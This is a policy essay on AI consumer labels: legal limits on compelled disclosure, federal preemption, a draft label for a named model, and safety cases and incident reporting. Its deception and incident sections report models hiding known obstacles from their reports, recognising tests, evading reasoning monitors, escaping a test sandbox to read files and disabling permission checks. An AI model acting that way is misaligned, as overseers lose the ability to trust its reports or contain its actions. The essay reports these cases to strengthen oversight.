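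A version number easily qualifies as factual and uncontroversial. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld labels stating the country where an animal was born, raised and slaughtered. Meat companies disliked the labels but did not dispute the facts on them. A developer could hardly dispute its own version number, a release date, or a statement that nobody has run a particular test.

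A benchmark score is defensible if the label states what happened in the test. "Answered 31 of 1,000 medical questions wrongly" is a fact even if the developer thinks the questions are bad, whereas "96.9 percent medically safe" adds a disputed claim about what the test measures. A developer could also reasonably object if the law required a test with known errors in its answer key, or made a small company pay for an expensive test. The agency should therefore publish evidence for each test it chooses and let the developer link to a response.

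A risk rating is the hardest part of the label to defend in court. In 2023 the federal appeals court for the western states blocked California from requiring a cancer warning on products containing the weedkiller glyphosate. The World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, but the EPA and others disagreed, so the court held that the warning was controversial. Experts disagree at least as much about whether an AI model could cause a catastrophe. The label could attribute the rating to the government so that the developer doesn't have to endorse it, but the glyphosate case suggests that a court might still block it.

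Requiring the developer to write its own risk assessment causes a different problem. In 2024 the same court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social-media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. X sued and persuaded the court that the reports would force it to take positions on controversial subjects. A developer could make a similar argument against being required to give an opinion on catastrophic risk, though a state could more easily defend requiring a summary of the tests the developer ran.

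xAI's challenge to AB 2013 is the most direct test of an AI disclosure law. In March 2026 a federal judge in California refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He found that it did not ask xAI for opinions about its datasets, and that the company had not shown that it would have to reveal trade secrets. The decision was preliminary and concerned training data, so it doesn't settle whether a state can require test scores. It does suggest that courts will accept dry descriptions of a product more readily than judgements about it.

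The government can avoid much of the compelled-speech problem by publishing risk ratings on an agency's own website, which doesn't require the developer to say anything. Until AI risk ratings have as much evidence behind them as NHTSA's star ratings for cars, the label could link to the agency's page instead of printing the rating.

### Whether Congress will override state laws

A federal law could also bar states from enforcing their own AI labels. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law.

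A federal override of state AI laws was proposed again in 2026, as part of a broader bargain. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on negotiations between Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Along with overriding state laws, their draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophes, and would let the government block some releases, subject to challenge in court. The negotiators had published no text by September 14, so the public could not tell whether the override would reach only laws on catastrophic risk or also a state's consumer label.

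H.R. 8094 has no clause overriding state law, so state disclosure laws would probably survive wherever a developer could obey both sets of rules. Developers could fairly complain that they might have to publish several versions of the same facts. Buyers would suffer too if one state counted refusals as wrong answers and another did not, because the same system would then have two official error rates.

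The fuel-economy label offers a narrower solution. A 1975 provision, still in force, lets a state have its own rule on disclosing a car's fuel economy only if that rule is identical to the federal one. Carmakers therefore print one figure nationwide, but states can still enforce the rule. Congress could do the same for AI by setting the label's entries and tests nationally and letting state attorneys general sue over false entries. But a state that wanted to add a test, such as how a chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager, would have to persuade the federal agency first.

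## A draft label filled in for one AI system

Any test a state added to a one-page label would leave less room for everything else. The draft below has twelve rows and describes GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on November 17, 2026.

The label's basic facts come from the launch. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) lists the model's price and the name that software uses to request it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's result on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives independent results on factual questions. The consistency figure comes from Humanity's First Exam, the Google researchers' benchmark of easy questions.

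The draft label uses, for harmful requests, the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats. The deception row relies on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) goes through the card's main findings one by one.

| Row | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | GPT-6.2 Astra, requested by software as "gpt-6.2-astra" | Willison |
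| Release date | November 17, 2026 | Willison |
| Price to businesses | $8 per million tokens (words or parts of words) read, $40 per million written | Willison |
| Knowledge cutoff | For OpenAI to declare | – |
| Data retention | For OpenAI to declare, for each type of account | – |
| Professional work | 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam | Newsroom America |
| Guessing | When it doesn't know a fact, guesses 59% of the time (maximum effort) | Artificial Analysis |
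| Consistency | 92.4% on easy questions, across repeated tries and related versions | Humanity's First Exam |
| Harmful requests | Refused every request to help evade the screening of DNA orders, with normal safeguards on | SecureBio |
| Deception | Leaves known obstacles out of its reports more often than GPT-6 Astra did (rate for OpenAI to declare) | Mowshowitz |
| Outside testing | SecureBio, on biological misuse; UK AI Security Institute, on alignment | SecureBio, Mowshowitz |
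| Last change | System card published November 17, 2026; changes to the system for OpenAI to declare | OpenAI |

"For OpenAI to declare" marks an entry that OpenAI must vouch for from its own records. It doesn't mean that OpenAI keeps the information secret. "Not tested" would be wrong here, because a company doesn't need a test to know when its training data ends. A law should distinguish the two phrases, or a developer could write "not tested" next to a fact it would rather not disclose. Entries can be short. Anthropic gave the knowledge cutoff of Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, in one line as "June 2026".

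The rows also don't all describe the same configuration. Artificial Analysis ran the model at maximum effort, and SecureBio tested several pre-release variants. A customer using a lower effort setting might get more or fewer guesses.

### Five questions for each row

A row earns its place if it does well on five questions:

1. Is the entry fixed for the life of the version?
2. Can an outsider check it?
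3. Does the same entry mean the same thing on another developer's label?
4. Could it change what a buyer decides?
5. Would it still be true in six months?

The first and last questions sound alike but differ, because an entry that could change at any time may still be unlikely to change. A company could change its data-retention policy on any day, for example, but on most days it won't.

| Row | Fixed? | Checkable? | Comparable? | Bears on a decision? | True in six months? |
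|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Release date | Yes | Yes | Yes | Slightly | Yes |
| Price to businesses | No | Yes | No | Yes | Probably |
| Knowledge cutoff | Yes | Partly | If the law defines it | Yes | Yes |
| Data retention | No | No | Partly | Yes | Probably |
| Professional work | No | Partly | No | Yes | Probably |
| Guessing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
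| Consistency | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Harmful requests | No | Partly | Partly | For few buyers | Doubtful |
| Deception | No | No | No | Yes | Doubtful |
| Outside testing | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Last change | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |

These answers are judgements, and a drafter could reasonably dispute some of them. No test result counts as fixed, because OpenAI can change the system without renaming it. The row that records the last change is supposed to change, so its "no" isn't a defect.

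### Price and professional work

Anyone can look up the price per token, but it fails on comparability. Willison notes that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 cost exactly the same per token, yet OpenAI says Astra completed Agents' Last Exam at 5 percent of Fable's cost. If that is right, a job that costs $1 with Astra would cost $20 with Fable. A price per token is like the price of gas without the car's mileage, so the row should instead give the cost of a standard set of tasks.

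The professional-work row gives the difference between two scores, which helps only a buyer who already knows how good GPT-6 Astra was. OpenAI also said that its new model was 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, but noted that Fable's published results leave out nine tasks on which a fallback model was used. Suppose the exam had 100 tasks and Fable solved 60 of the 91 that counted. Its score would be 66 percent, but it would be 60 if the nine counted as failures and 69 if they all counted as successes. The choice of rule could therefore change Fable's score by more than the 5.5 points separating the two models.

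OpenAI also chose which result to put first. Artificial Analysis found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra on its own index of programming tasks, so a label with a programming row would have made the new version look less impressive.

Missing details can make even an absolute score hard to check. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, on the system card for GPT-6 Astra. They complained that the card had "barely any details" about OpenAI's internal test for made-up answers and omitted even the number of questions. Readers need that number to calculate a margin of error.

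The guessing row does better because one outside company runs the same test on many developers' models. Its wording still needs care, because a rate of 59 percent means that the model gives a wrong answer to 59 percent of the questions it doesn't get right, not to 59 percent of all questions. If it got 700 of 1,000 questions right, it would decline 123 of the remaining 300 and answer 177 wrongly, which the label could give as 177 wrong answers per 1,000 questions.

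### Harmful requests

Companies that make custom DNA screen orders to avoid supplying parts of a dangerous virus. One of SecureBio's tests measures whether an AI agent will help someone get around that screening. GPT-6.2 Astra is trained to refuse such requests, and separate filters, called classifiers, add a second layer of protection.

SecureBio received access on October 26. With the classifiers switched off, an early variant refused 2.1 percent of the requests, whereas earlier OpenAI models at the same stage had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this on October 30, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused 100 percent. Every variant with the full safeguards refused 100 percent.

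The label would therefore have read "refused every request" both before and after the repair. A buyer who saw it in October could not have known that one of the two layers was hardly working. That layer matters because an attacker may get past the classifiers, and OpenAI can turn them off for customers it trusts.

A refusal rate also doesn't show what the model could do if it didn't refuse. On a test of practical virology, SecureBio's first variant answered about 61 percent of the questions correctly, against 21.6 percent for human experts. That score leaves out refused questions, so it measures the model's knowledge rather than the help an ordinary customer would get. Both measures matter to a government, but they don't help a parent choose a homework assistant. For parents, the row should cover something more relevant to them, such as conversations about self-harm.

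### Deception

The deception row has the worst results in the table. In the new system card's section on "blocker deception", OpenAI reports that the model is more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when it describes its work. For example, it might tell a programmer that a job is finished even though one of the tests never ran.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes GPT-6 Astra in relative terms. It reports that the model drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own programming tasks. That could mean a drop from 20 flags to 10 or from 2,000 to 1,000. Someone comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with a Google or Anthropic model needs a rate measured the same way for all three.

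*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu et al., 2025) defines "agentic upward deception" as behaviour in which an agent runs into an obstacle, hides its failure and does something the user never asked for without reporting it. An agency could build a standard test from this definition by giving each system 200 tasks with a broken tool and counting how many final reports mention the fault.

Such a count might still mislead, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor. In some of OpenAI's experiments, it was also better at getting past monitors that read its written reasoning. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised it to add the general caveat that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

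### Data retention and the last change

An outsider can read a company's data retention policy but can't inspect its servers to check whether the data has been deleted. The retention row still belongs on the label, because a regulator can enforce the company's promise and a hospital may be unable to use a product without it.

A developer would need to print two dates for the last change, one for the label and one for the system. The change logs that companies now publish mostly record edits to the document. Anthropic's corrections to its system card for Claude Fable 5 included fixing figures in three sections that were labeled "Mythos" instead of "Fable". The two are the same model with different safeguards, so the error attributed results to a product that most customers couldn't buy. A correction like that should change the label's date but not the system's.

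### Drug leaflets

A better-written label may not fix the rows that fail. Three other instruments deal with risks that are hard to quantify, and each would add something different.

The Food and Drug Administration approves the text of the leaflets that come with many prescription drugs in the United States, so a manufacturer can't soften a warning on its own. In January 2013, for example, the agency required every company that sold zolpidem, a sleeping pill best known as Ambien, to halve the recommended dose for women, from 10 milligrams to 5. Women clear the drug more slowly than men, and some still had enough of it in their blood the next morning to impair their driving.

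A regulator with the same power over AI could set the wording of the deception row, so two developers with the same evidence would have to print the same warning. That would make labels much easier to compare. But approval doesn't guarantee accuracy, since doctors had prescribed zolpidem for about 20 years before its recommended dose changed.

Approval is also slow. The agency's usual target for deciding on a new drug is about ten months, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. A regulator working at that pace would often approve a leaflet after most customers had stopped using the model. Drafters of AI label rules could copy a partial solution from drug law. The maker of a brand-name drug can strengthen a warning at once and seek approval afterwards, but must wait for approval before weakening one.

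### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a reasoned argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is organised like one. Its chapter on misalignment, meaning behaviour the developer did not intend, makes eight numbered claims. One is that the models are very unlikely to have a severe, widespread fault that nobody has noticed. Anthropic supports this claim with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments in which it designed training to go wrong, a review of how it trained these models, and the results of its alignment tests.

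Setting out the argument like this lets a critic attack a particular step. Suppose each of the four lines had a one-in-five chance of being misleading. If they were independent, all four would mislead in only 1 case in 625. If they all relied on the models not recognising a test, the chance could be as high as one in five. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, so that assumption is probably the step to examine first.

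A safety case would link the test result in the deception row to a conclusion about risk. For harmful requests, it would explain how the two layers of protection work together and what happens if one fails. It could not replace a row on the label, because Anthropic's argument on misalignment is more than 50 pages long and a buyer won't read it. That argument is also about catastrophes, mostly ones that could start with Anthropic's own use of its models. A hospital that wanted to know whether an assistant was safe on its wards would need a separate case for that use.

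Another weakness is that the company judges its own argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.2 falls short of the company's higher threshold for biological danger, but objects that nobody outside Anthropic knows what result would have crossed it. A law requiring safety cases should make developers state in advance what evidence would change their conclusion, and should require someone else to review their answer. The label could then include one line with the reviewer's name, the date and a link.

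### Incident reporting

Leaflets and safety cases draw mostly on evidence from before release. Incident reports would add evidence from afterwards, when far more people use the system in ways no tester thought of.

Anthropic described one incident in its card for Claude Fable 5.1. During outside testing, a partner saw the less restricted version, Mythos 5.1, exploit a flaw in its closed environment and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity and said it was reporting it for transparency. In the same card, the company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures of other incidents during cybersecurity tests. Those other incidents would not have changed the capability rows on a label.

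California's SB 53 already requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. The definition mainly covers deaths, injuries and signs of catastrophic risk, so the file-reading episode would probably not qualify. A reporting duty meant to support a consumer label would need a lower threshold that includes ordinary harms, such as dangerously wrong medical advice.

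Incident counts are easy to misread. Anthropic's internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters, or launching helper programs with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored responses. Even a rate that low could mean almost 1,000 cases in 10 million responses. A company that monitors carefully will also find more incidents than one that barely monitors, so the label should link to a public list of incidents for that version instead of printing a total, and the law should penalise concealment much more heavily than a high count.

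Incident reporting would be the most useful of the three to pair with a first AI label. It doesn't depend on a regulator keeping up with releases, and it is the only one that could show the deception row was wrong.

### A checklist for judging an AI label law

1. **Purpose.** Does the law name what the label is for, and what evidence would show that it had failed? "Transparency" isn't enough.
2. **Product.** Does each label identify a dated version and its configuration? Does the developer have to issue a new one when the system has drifted far enough from the version on the label, even through many small updates?
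3. **Maker and seller.** If a second company changes the instructions, tools or filters, who has to retest the system, and whose label does the customer see first?
4. **Entries.** Could evidence prove each entry false? Must the issuer write "not tested" where nobody ran a test, and is that phrase off limits for facts in its own records? Does the law send risks that don't fit in a row to a safety case or an incident list?
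5. **Tests.** Do all developers take the same test under the same rules, including the rule for refusals and fallback models? Can an agency replace a worn-out test without a new statute?
6. **Checks.** Can a public body demand the exact version on sale and put unseen questions to it? Who pays for that, and does the law protect outsiders who test the system without permission?
7. **Layout.** Will buyers see the label before they commit, with counts they can understand and no overall grade? Can software read the same entries?
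8. **Penalties.** What counts as one violation, who can bring a case, and would a company that inflated a score lose more than it gained?
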